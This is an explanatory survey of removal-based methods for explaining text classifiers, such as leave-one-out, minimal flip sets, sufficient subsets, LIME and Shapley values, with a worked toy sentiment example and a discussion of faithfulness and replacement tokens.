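# Explaining text classifiers by removing words, and how faithful the explanations are

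## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by removing words?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into predefined categories, such as a spam filter or a program that divides film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The larger ones contain so many internal numbers that nobody can tell, by reading them, why a particular email went to the spam folder. One common way to find out is to delete or mask some words, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. Researchers call this removal, or ablation. If removing a word changes the output, the word mattered to the output, at least in that text.

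### From words to a label

Classifiers usually reach a label in two steps. They compute a number for the label, the score, and then compare it with a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, describe a simple version in which each feature of the text, such as a word, has a weight. A positive weight is evidence for the label and a negative weight is evidence against it, so a classifier looking for praise might give "awesome" a high weight and "abysmal" a very negative one. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in front of it, adds a constant called the bias, and so arrives at the score, z. To get a probability it applies the sigmoid function,

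σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. "Positive if the probability is above 0.5" and "positive if the score is above 0" are therefore the same rule. Another name for the score is the logit.

An invented classifier scores the three-word film review "warm, funny, moving". It has a bias of −1.2 and gives "warm" a weight of 2, "funny" 1.5 and "moving" 1. The score is −1.2 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.3, which gives a probability of 0.964 and a positive label. An empty review would be labelled negative because the bias is negative.

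Whoever runs a classifier can change the labels it assigns by moving its threshold. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), lowering the threshold on a hate score to catch more hateful tweets filled the output with tweets wrongly flagged as hateful.

Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their scores are seldom simple sums of each token's contribution, since the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Removing words still works on these classifiers because it requires only their output.

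### One decision or the whole model

Removing words explains why a classifier gave a particular document its label. Researchers call this a local, or instance-level, explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all documents. For a classifier with word weights, the obvious global explanation is a list of the words with the largest weights, but such lists are surprisingly unhelpful for text.

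In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost examined a classifier with a vocabulary of 73,730 words that flagged web pages with adult content so that advertisers could avoid them. Different pages triggered the classifier with different words, so it took a list of more than 2,000 of the highest-weighted words to explain half of the flagged pages they tested. Explaining a single page usually took fewer than two dozen words. One page lost its "adult" label once "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" were all removed. "Welcome" is a plausible signal because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

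### Taking a word away

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a "method of difference" for finding causes, which compares a case in which something happens with a case that differs in only one circumstance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect removal to Mill's method and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines that one event had not happened and asks whether the outcome would still have followed. They count 26 explanation methods, for text and other kinds of data, that are based on removing.

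Removing words can identify causes of the classifier's output. If the score falls when "warm" is removed, the classifier responds to "warm", but this doesn't show whether the critic enjoyed the film. Mill's comparison also requires that nothing else change, and a sentence missing a word may differ from ordinary text in other ways too. How to replace the removed word is a separate research problem.

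The three-word review is short enough to try every possible removal.

| Words left | Score | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, funny, moving | 3.3 | 0.964 | positive |
| warm, funny | 2.3 | 0.909 | positive |
| warm, moving | 1.8 | 0.858 | positive |
| funny, moving | 1.3 | 0.786 | positive |
| warm | 0.8 | 0.690 | positive |
| funny | 0.3 | 0.574 | positive |
| moving | −0.2 | 0.450 | negative |
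| none | −1.2 | 0.231 | negative |

The simplest procedure, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records the change in output. Here the score falls by 2 without "warm", by 1.5 without "funny" and by 1 without "moving". These drops rank the words and, in a classifier this simple, equal their weights. The label stays positive all three times, so someone who looked only at the label would conclude that none of the words mattered, even though together they are the only reason it is positive.

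The predicted label changes, which is called a label flip, only if both "warm" and "funny" are removed. Removing them leaves a score of −0.2, while removing "warm" and "moving" leaves 0.3 and removing "funny" and "moving" leaves 0.8. Removing all three words also flips the label, but "moving" doesn't need to be removed. So "warm" and "funny" form the review's only minimal flip set, a set of words whose joint removal flips the label when removing only some of them does not. Martens and Provost proposed using such sets to explain a document's label. Finding one in a longer document requires a search because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words.

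A change in score and a label flip are different measurements. For example, "moving" adds a full point to the score but is not in the minimal flip set. Whether the label flips also depends on the threshold. If a website displays a review as positive only when the probability is at least 0.8, removing "warm" alone now flips the label, because it leaves a probability of 0.786, but the changes in score stay the same.

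Removing a word can change the probability by different amounts depending on which other words remain, even when the change in score is the same. Removing "warm" from the full review lowers the probability by about 0.18, but removing it after "funny" is already gone lowers the probability by about 0.41. The score drops by 2 in both cases. Because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at its ends, the same drop in score changes the probability less when the classifier is confident.

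### Necessary and sufficient words

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that calling a word "important" can mean two things. The word is necessary for the label if changing it would change the label, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the label whatever happened to the rest of the text. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as largely necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless.

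In the three-word review, no single word is necessary. "Warm" is sufficient on its own, with a score of 0.8, and so is "funny", with a score of 0.3, but "moving" is not.

Because "warm" alone or "funny" alone is enough to keep the label, any removal that flips the label must take out both. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives the general rule that every minimal set whose change can alter a decision shares at least one member with every minimal set that suffices for it. The rule assumes a strict sense of "suffices". *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) applies the same two definitions to simple text-reading machines. It links sufficient sets to the question "why this label?" and sets whose change can alter the label to "why not another?".

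Work on text often uses a looser test, in which a set of words is sufficient if the label stays the same when all the other words are removed. In the strict sense, the label must stay the same whichever of the other words are removed. The two tests agree for the review because every word counts in the label's favour. They disagree about "warm" if we add a fourth word, "dull", with a weight of −2. The full score is then 1.3, still positive, and "warm" by itself still scores 0.8, so it passes the looser test. But it fails the strict test, because removing "funny" and "moving" but keeping "dull" gives a score of −1.2.

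Necessity and sufficiency also come in degrees. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the sufficiency of a factor as the probability of the label given that the factor is present, and its necessity as the probability that the factor is present given the label. If the eight rows of the table count equally, "warm" has a sufficiency of 1, because all four versions that contain it are positive, and a necessity of 0.67, because it occurs in four of the six positive versions. "Moving" has a sufficiency of 0.75 and a necessity of 0.5. Balkır and colleagues define necessity differently, as the chance that changing the word changes the label, so a necessity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. On the same eight rows, their definition gives "warm" a necessity of only 0.5, because removing it flips two of the four versions that contain it.

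In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use "necessary reason" in a sense close to the one above, for a part of the input without which the decision would have been different. They use "sufficient reason" differently, for a change that is enough to alter the decision, such as a higher income that would have got a refused loan approved.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

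An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that research on natural language processing (NLP) often confuses plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depends on. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this situation.

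Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its prediction is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

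The distinction matters more now that language models write fluent explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was wrong.

Removal has one clear advantage over a written explanation, which is that anyone who can run the classifier can check the result. "Without 'warm' and 'funny' the label is negative" is true of the classifier above, but it is incomplete, and a reader who concluded that "moving" played no part would be mistaken. Such statements leave out more of what produced the output when the evidence is spread over dozens of words, and there is no agreed way to measure how much they leave out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through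 indirect measures, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

### Who uses such explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that explanations of single predictions went mostly to engineers checking their own models. At one organisation, a quality team looked for the smallest number of words it had to alter in a post to flip the sentiment label. Martens and Provost found that explanations also expose errors in the data. Their classifier had apparently got some pages wrong that people had labelled harmless, but the explanations were full of words such as "hardcore" and "explicit", which suggested that the human labels were mistaken. Auditors look for classifiers that rely on the wrong words. If "women" is almost enough on its own to produce the label "hateful",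 the classifier is likely to flag innocent sentences about women. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, deleted a fake-news classifier's most heavily weighted words to learn what its near-perfect results depended on. For moderators, who have to judge flagged posts quickly, the evidence is about highlighting in general. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat and found that marking the harmful parts of a post and saying what was wrong with them saved 1.34 seconds on an average of 18.14, or 7.4%, while quoting the general rule saved no time. Most of those highlights came from human annotators, so removing words might save moderators a similar amount of time if it picked out the right words.

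## How are the words that matter found?

A reader can try every combination of removals in a three-word review, but a text with n different words has 2^n possible versions, which is about 1.1 trillion for forty words. Practical methods call the classifier on only a small fraction of these versions, and the number of calls largely determines how much computation an explanation takes.

Covert and colleagues show that any method that explains a model by removing words is defined by how it removes them, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the results. These three choices are independent, so two methods with very different names may differ in only one of them. Most procedures for finding important words work with any way of removing a word, and differ mainly in the output they measure and how they summarise the results.

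### Removing one word at a time

Let N be the set of all words in the text, and v(S) the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are left. Leave-one-out gives each word i the value

v(N) − v(N without i).

This takes n + 1 calls, one for the full text and one for each word. No call depends on the result of another, so they can run as a batch.

The output can be the score, the probability or something computed from them. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the log-likelihood of the correct label. If P(e) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of text e, then L(e) = −log P(e) is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and grows as P(e) falls. The importance of a word is the relative change

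I = [L(e without the word) − L(e)] / L(e),

averaged over the test examples that contain the word. The formula printed in 2016 has the opposite sign, but its values could then never rise above 1, and the published results go up to 104.

Suppose "positive" is the correct label for the three-word review. L is 0.036 for the full text and 0.241 without "warm", which gives "warm" an importance of 5.7. "Funny" gets 3.2 and "moving" 1.6. "Warm" is about three and a half times as important as "moving" by this measure, although it has only twice the effect on the score.

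Dividing by L also produces very large values when the model was nearly certain. In sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" had an importance of 104 for a bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network that was then among the best for text, and 3.3 for a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues took such gaps as a sign that the LSTM focuses better on sentiment words, but part of the gap may be due only to the LSTM being more confident.

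The model's output was compared with the correct label, not the predicted one, so a negative value means that the model does better without the word. Such values help to find errors. "Skip" had a value of −0.83 in a positive sentence that told readers to skip work to see the film. "Revelatory" had a value of −0.90 in a negative sentence that called a film flat but praised one performance in it.

Leave-one-out can miss words that matter in combination. Removing any one word from the three-word review doesn't change its label. Covert and colleagues warn that a group of related words can get values near zero even when the group is important. Other methods therefore remove several words together.

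### Searching for a set that flips the label

Martens and Provost use minimal flip sets as explanations, so removing all the words in an explanation must change the label, and removing only some of them must not. Removing a word means removing every occurrence of it. This definition suits labels such as "adult", which a page gets because of something in it, but not a default label, which a page gets when there is no evidence for any other, because removing words seldom changes a default label.

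A document can have minimal flip sets of different sizes, such as one of two words and another of five. A user may want the smallest, all of them, or whichever one the search finds first.

The obvious procedure is to try removing each word on its own, then each pair, and so on. Martens and Provost consider this practical only for very short texts such as search queries and tweets. A document with 100 different words has 161,700 sets of three words and about 75 million sets of five.

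Their own algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), follows the most promising removals first:

1. Remove each word on its own. Record any word that flips the label as an explanation, and keep the others as partial explanations.
2. Take the partial explanation whose removal has lowered the score most.
3. Extend it by one word in every possible way, but skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
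4. Test the new sets. Record those that flip the label, keep the rest as partial explanations, and return to step 2.

The published version stops after 30 rounds of extension. Skipping sets in step 3, called pruning, misses no minimal explanations, because a set that contains a smaller explanation cannot be minimal.

On the three-word review, no single removal flips the label, so the algorithm extends "warm", whose removal lowered the score the most. Removing "warm" and "moving" leaves a score of 0.3, which is still positive. Removing "warm" and "funny" leaves −0.2, which is negative, so the algorithm has found the minimal flip set after six calls. If it continues, it tests removing "funny" and "moving", which leaves 0.8, and then stops because pruning rules out testing the removal of all three words.

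When the classifier simply adds up word weights, finding a first set of k words takes

1 + n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1)

calls. For a ten-word set in a document of 100 words this is 956 calls, whereas there are about 17 trillion sets of ten words to choose from.

Martens and Provost prove that the first set SEDC finds for such a linear classifier is as small as possible. A word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value in the document, such as 1 if it is present or the number of times it occurs. SEDC removes words in order of contribution, largest first. Suppose the label flips after k removals. After k − 1 removals, the score is still above the threshold, and removing any other k − 1 words could not lower it further, because SEDC has already removed the largest contributions. No set smaller than k can therefore flip the label. The proof also holds if the classifier uses a sigmoid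 to turn the score into a probability, since the sigmoid keeps scores in the same order.

The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose a text has five words and the classifier has a bias of −3.5. Three of the words add 1 each, and the other two add a total of 3 if either or both are present. The full score is 2.5. Removing the pair leaves −0.5, so the smallest flip set has two words. But removing either member of the pair alone changes nothing, so SEDC starts with the other three words, removes them one after another until the score is also −0.5, and reports that three-word set first. The guarantee also fails for classifiers that choose among several labels by combining two-way classifiers.

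With a nonlinear classifier, the set SEDC finds may not even be minimal. Martens and Provost suggest checking whether any part of the set would be enough, though they never needed this step in their tests. They also tried to shorten explanations by swapping two words for one, three for two, and so on. This saved a single word in fewer than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation. The result is encouraging but does not rule out smaller sets, because the swaps covered only a limited number of combinations. The classifiers were also all support-vector machines, which were common at the time.

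### Training a second network to search

Li and colleagues set themselves almost the same problem, to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, but solved it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They trained a second neural network, called the policy, to go through a text and decide for each word whether to remove it. The classifier then labels what is left. If D is the set of removed words and |D| the number of words in it, the reward is

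1 / |D| if the label changes, and 0 if it doesn't.

For the three-word review, removing "warm" and "funny" would earn a reward of 1/2, removing all three words would earn 1/3, and any other removal would earn nothing. Another term penalises the policy each time it switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence, so that it tends to remove whole phrases. The classifier stays fixed during this training.

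The policy selects words using the classifier's internal representation of each word, so unlike SEDC it needs access to the model's internals. Most of the computation is in training. After that, it can process a new text with about two calls to the classifier, one to obtain the representations and one to check the label. The sets of words it finds are not guaranteed to be minimal.

Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The policy had to remove more words to change an LSTM's ratings than to change those of a memory network, a model that can look back at particular words and sentences. For the LSTM, it also sometimes removed passages about aspects of the hotel other than the one being rated. They concluded that the memory network was the better model. However, the true smallest set of words is unknown,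 so a long list of removed words could instead mean that the policy searched badly.

### Keeping just enough words

Another approach is to search for words that are enough to keep the label. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these words a sufficient input subset. The classifier's output for this subset alone must reach a chosen threshold, and no smaller part of the subset may reach it. This is the looser test of sufficiency, in which all the other words are missing.

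The algorithm searches backwards from the full text. It removes the word whose loss lowers the output least, and repeats this with the remaining words until none are left. It then puts words back, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold again. These restored words are the first sufficient subset. The algorithm removes them from the full text and repeats the procedure on the rest, stopping when the output for the remaining words no longer reaches the threshold.

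The algorithm first removes "moving" from the three-word review, then "funny", then "warm". It adds "warm" back first, and that word is enough by itself, with a score of 0.8. Without "warm" the review still scores 1.3, so the algorithm starts again and finds that "funny" is also enough. Only "moving" remains, and its score of −0.2 is too low, so the search ends with two sufficient subsets of one word each.

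Removing n words in this way takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 calls, or about n²/2, so a text of 100 words needs about 5,000 calls for each subset. Carter and colleagues point out that the calls within each step can run in parallel. They keep removing words after the output falls below the threshold, because a nonlinear model's output can rise again and stopping early could miss a smaller subset. They work backwards because each test then includes all the remaining words together. A search that started from an empty text and added the best single word each time could overlook two words that affect the output only as a pair.

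Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single word from a subset brings the output below the threshold. This is weaker than the definition, because removing two words at once might still leave the output high enough. They also prove that removing all the subsets together always brings the output below the threshold, as long as some words remain. In the review, the two subsets together form the minimal flip set, but in other cases they can contain more words than are needed to flip the label. For example, if four words add 1 each and the label requires a total of 2, the search finds two pairs, covering all four words, although removing any three would flip the label.

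The subsets never share a word, which keeps their number small, but a word that could be combined equally well with any of several others appears with only one of them. The method is most informative when a text contains separate pieces of evidence that are each enough on their own. For an idealised classifier whose output is the highest of several separate parts, the method provably returns every part as its own subset. If the output is the lowest of the parts instead, the method returns a single subset containing all of them.

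Carter and colleagues prefer sufficient subsets to flip sets because the effect of removing a flip set depends on the rest of the text, and because a search for words whose removal changes a decision can find odd combinations that are hard to interpret. However, sufficient subsets cannot explain a label that the classifier also gives to an empty text.

### Averaging over many random removals

In the methods above, each removal depends on earlier results. Another approach is to remove words at random many times and look for patterns in the classifier's outputs.

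*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) uses this approach to find sets of words. Its method, FRED, creates about 3,000 versions of a text, changing each word in each version with a probability of one half. For any set of words, it compares the average confidence over all versions with the average over the versions in which the whole set is gone. It reports the smallest set that lowers the average by a chosen share, 15% by default, so the label need not flip. In one example, with the required drop set at 50%, the set for "poor drinks, decent food, great service" was "decent" and "great".

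All the calls to the classifier happen before the search begins, so testing another set requires no more calls. But the results for large sets are less reliable. Lopardo and colleagues allow sets of up to ten words, and only about three of the 3,000 versions (one in 1,024) lack all ten words of a given set. They chose the number of versions so that at least one such version would very probably exist.

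LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method from 2016, gives each word a number. It looks for a simple additive formula that imitates the classifier on altered versions of one text. Each word i has a coefficient b_i, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(S) · [b₀ + Σ b_i − v(S)]² + Ω(b),

where the first sum runs over the versions S and the second over the words present in S. The square measures how far the formula is from the classifier's output. The weight π(S) decides how much each version counts, and usually favours versions close to the original text. Ω(b) is a penalty that often pushes small coefficients to zero to keep the explanation short. In principle the sum covers all 2^n versions. In practice LIME draws a sample, and the number of calls is the size of the sample.

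The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For text, the players are words. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one, in every possible order. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in output at the moment the word joins:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

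where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

The three words of the review can be added in six orders. "Warm" comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.458 each time. It comes second in two others, adding 0.334 after "funny" and 0.408 after "moving". It comes last in the other two and adds 0.179 each time. Its average contribution across the six orders is 0.336.

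Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty text. Two words with the same effect as each other in every context get the same value, and a word that never changes the output gets zero. For reasons like these, Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries. But it is an average, and does not show which combinations of words would flip the label.

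An exact calculation generally needs all 2^n versions. One shortcut is to sample random orders, at about n calls for each. Kernel SHAP, from 2017, instead fits an additive formula as LIME does, but without the penalty and with the weights

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, so the formula must match the classifier exactly on those two. The other weights are largest for versions with very few or very many words missing. In a forty-word text, the versions missing one word have a combined weight about ten times that of the versions missing exactly twenty. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list Kernel SHAP, exact Shapley values and this kind of weighted regression as ways to compute the same quantity. Kernel SHAP estimates that quantity when it uses only a sample of the versions.

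### How the methods relate

Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's formula gives other known measures if the penalty is dropped and the weights π(S) are changed. If only the full text and the versions missing one word have nonzero weight, the coefficients are the leave-one-out values. If only the empty text and the single words do, the coefficients are the effects of adding each word alone. Equal weights for all versions give the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that averages a word's effect equally over all sets of other words.

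For the score of the three-word review, all four measures agree, with 2 for "warm", 1.5 for "funny" and 1 for "moving". They disagree about the probability:

| Word | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Added on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.179 | 0.345 | 0.336 | 0.458 |
| funny | 0.106 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| moving | 0.056 | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.219 |

Removing all three words lowers the probability by 0.73. The Shapley values add up to this figure, while the leave-one-out values add up to 0.34 and the values for words on their own to 1.02. The columns can differ and all be correct because each measures something different about the same eight versions of the review. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which anyone publishing its results should state.

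Covert and colleagues do not include SEDC, FRED or sufficient input subsets in their list of 26 methods, but the same three choices describe them. These methods give a set of words as their summary instead of a number for each word.

| Method | Output it watches | Result | Model calls for n words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | score, probability or log-likelihood | a number for each word | n + 1 |
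| SEDC | label and score | minimal flip sets | about n for each round |
| Reinforcement learning | label | one flip set | many in training, then about two |
| Sufficient input subsets | score or probability, against a threshold | separate sufficient sets | about n²/2 for each set |
| FRED | average confidence | smallest set with a chosen effect | about 3,000 |
| LIME | usually the probability | a number for each word | size of the sample |
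| Shapley value | score or probability | a number for each word | 2^n, or a sample |

Martens and Provost object that a list of numbers for hundreds of words doesn't show which combination of words produced the label. A flip set does, and anyone can check it with one call to the classifier. Covert and colleagues argue, however, that a set shows only whether a word is in or out, and that it depends on settings such as the threshold. They add that a method may pick one word from a group of related words and leave out the rest, which can mislead readers into thinking the omitted words don't matter.

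### How hard it is to find the smallest set

SEDC and backward selection are shortcuts, and for neural networks there is a mathematical reason to use them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about a single decision for different types of classifier. The classifiers they studied choose between two labels and take yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present.

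One question is whether switching at most k features, by removing words or adding absent ones, can change the label. For linear classifiers, Barceló and colleagues answer it quickly by sorting the features by importance and switching the top k. Decision trees also allow a fast method. For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A method that did would also make it possible to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

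Minimal flip sets allow only removals, so this is not quite the same problem, but the proof can be adapted. Barceló and colleagues start from a known hard problem: choosing the fewest junctions in a street network so that every street has a chosen junction on at least one end. They build a neural network whose label for an empty input changes only when the features switched on correspond to junctions that cover every street. If every feature is reversed, so that the text starts with all its words and each switch removes one, finding the smallest flip set is just as hard. The original construction also applies to finding the smallest set of words that keeps the label when all others are missing, the looser kind of sufficient set.

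Barceló and colleagues study sufficient sets in the strict sense, where the label must stay the same whatever values the other features take. Finding the smallest such set is easy for linear classifiers but NP-complete for decision trees, even though people usually consider trees easy to understand. For neural networks, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. Even checking whether a given set is strictly sufficient is hard for a neural network, whereas the looser test needs only one call to the network.

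Another approach is to count how many completions of a partly fixed input get a positive label. The count gives the probability of that label when some words are fixed and each of the others is present or absent at random. Exact counting is easy for decision trees but hard for linear classifiers and neural networks. For linear classifiers, a fast method can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks in general.

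These results all concern the worst case. They show that no known fast method works for every neural network and every text, but a particular network may still be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues name this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. Researchers have since studied when explanations can be computed efficiently for combinations of several models, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), and for additive models, in *Additive Models Explained* (2025).

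## What should take the place of a removed word?

Removing a word causes no problem for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and represents a text by how often each word in its vocabulary occurs. For a classifier like Martens and Provost's, removing "welcome" from a page sets one count to zero. Almost all the page's other counts are already zero, and many training pages don't contain "welcome" either, so the altered page is not unusual.

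The output of most modern classifiers depends on the order of the words and on their neighbours. Removing "funny" from "a warm and funny film" either leaves "a warm and film" or requires something else to fill the gap. Both can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. The classifier's score may then fall because "funny" mattered or because the text has become strange.

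Researchers have tried at least six replacements:

| Replacement | What happens to "a warm and funny film" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It becomes "a warm and film" | Broken grammar, and later words move up |
| Mask token | A special symbol for a hidden word takes the place of "funny" | The classifier's training texts seldom contain the symbol |
| Unknown or padding token | A symbol for unreadable text, or a filler that normally evens out text lengths, takes its place | Neither normally appears in the middle of a sentence |
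| Zero vector | The numbers that represent "funny" all become 0 | No real word has this representation |
| Attention mask | The position stays, but the network ignores it | Training rarely includes such gaps |
| Language model | It becomes, for example, "a warm and gentle film" | The new word is evidence too |

The mask token is a candidate for BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers often turn into classifiers, because BERT was originally trained to predict words hidden by this token. However, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that this training usually hides only about 15% of the words, whereas explanation methods may hide any share. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns BERT into a classifier, normally uses complete texts, so the model is likely to lose much of what it had learned about the mask token.

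### Averaging over likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed replacing a word with every word that could plausibly stand in its place and averaging the results. The probability of label y without word i is then

P(y | text without i) = Σ P(y | text with w in place of i) · P(w | rest of the text),

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. The classifier supplies the first factor. BERT supplies the second, which is the likelihood of w in that position. The importance of the original word is the fall in log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), between the real text and this average.

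BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the full sum would take more than 30,000 calls to the classifier for each word explained. Kim and colleagues therefore included only candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001 and rescaled the result.

In one of their examples, a classifier gives the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. The second comma hardly seems important, but its importance depends heavily on what replaces it:

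| In place of the second comma | Probability of "positive" | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Padding token | 0.890 | 2.5 |
| "a" | 0.977 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.457 | 5.8 |

BERT gives "a" and "not" likelihoods of only 0.009 and 0.002 here. If the comma had all the remaining likelihood, the average probability would be 0.978 and the comma's importance would be only 0.07, which seems reasonable for a comma.

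Averaging also changes what a word is compared with, from its absence to the words that might have been there instead. In a negative review that called something a "bit" disappointing, Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative label, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher.

In film reviews whose individual words people had tagged as positive, negative or neutral, the neutral words received an average importance of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with the padding token. This suggests that the padding token makes unimportant words look important, although a classifier can also rely on words that people consider neutral.

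### How models respond to broken text

Broken text can also have the opposite effect, leaving a model confident when it should not be. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated this with a procedure called input reduction:

1. Estimate each word's leave-one-out value, using the probability of the model's original prediction.
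2. Delete the least important word.
3. Repeat with the remaining words, and stop before the prediction changes.

To save time, they approximated step 1 with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They also tried removing words in several orders to find the shortest result. The remaining words are sufficient in the looser sense.

Feng and colleagues tested neural networks of the time on three tasks. The first two were answering questions about a paragraph and answering questions about an image. In both, they shortened the questions to an average of 2.3 words, and they left the paragraph intact. The third task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 words.

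When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across all examples, confidence fell slightly on the paragraph questions and the sentence pairs, and rose on the image questions.

People could not do the same. With the shortened versions, their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When asked to choose between a shortened text and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

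Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for high confidence on real examples but doesn't reward low confidence on nonsense. A method that looks for drops in confidence can therefore miss an important word, because the network stays confident whatever is removed.

However, some odd results have causes other than the method. The first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", although the paragraph described where two different teams had practised. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is right to give "Broncos" a low value, because the model neglected it. The paragraphs and images also stayed complete, so a model could have found many of the answers with hardly any help from the question. If it keeps its answer when only "did" is left, that doesn't show that "did" produced the answer.

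Importance values were also unstable. In another question, removing a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, and the shortened paragraph questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average. The shortened sentence pairs grew less, from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

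### Which replacement disturbs a classifier least

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five replacements. They trained BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on film reviews and sentence pairs, ten times each with different random starting points. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Because they applied every replacement to the same missing words, any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

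The mask token and the attention mask were the least disruptive options, although Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because they expected it to cause obvious problems. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate with deletion than with the attention mask.

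Averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than ten points worse than the best replacement, probably because the model has little context when most of the words are missing, and its suggestions may point to the wrong label.

Accuracy is only a proxy for how unusual an input is to a model. Hase and colleagues' more basic argument is that masking can make explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Explaining one of its decisions by masking means comparing its output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. No training example contains that token, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings chosen by the developer. The explanation therefore depends on them too,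 although people would take it to show what the classifier had learned from its data.

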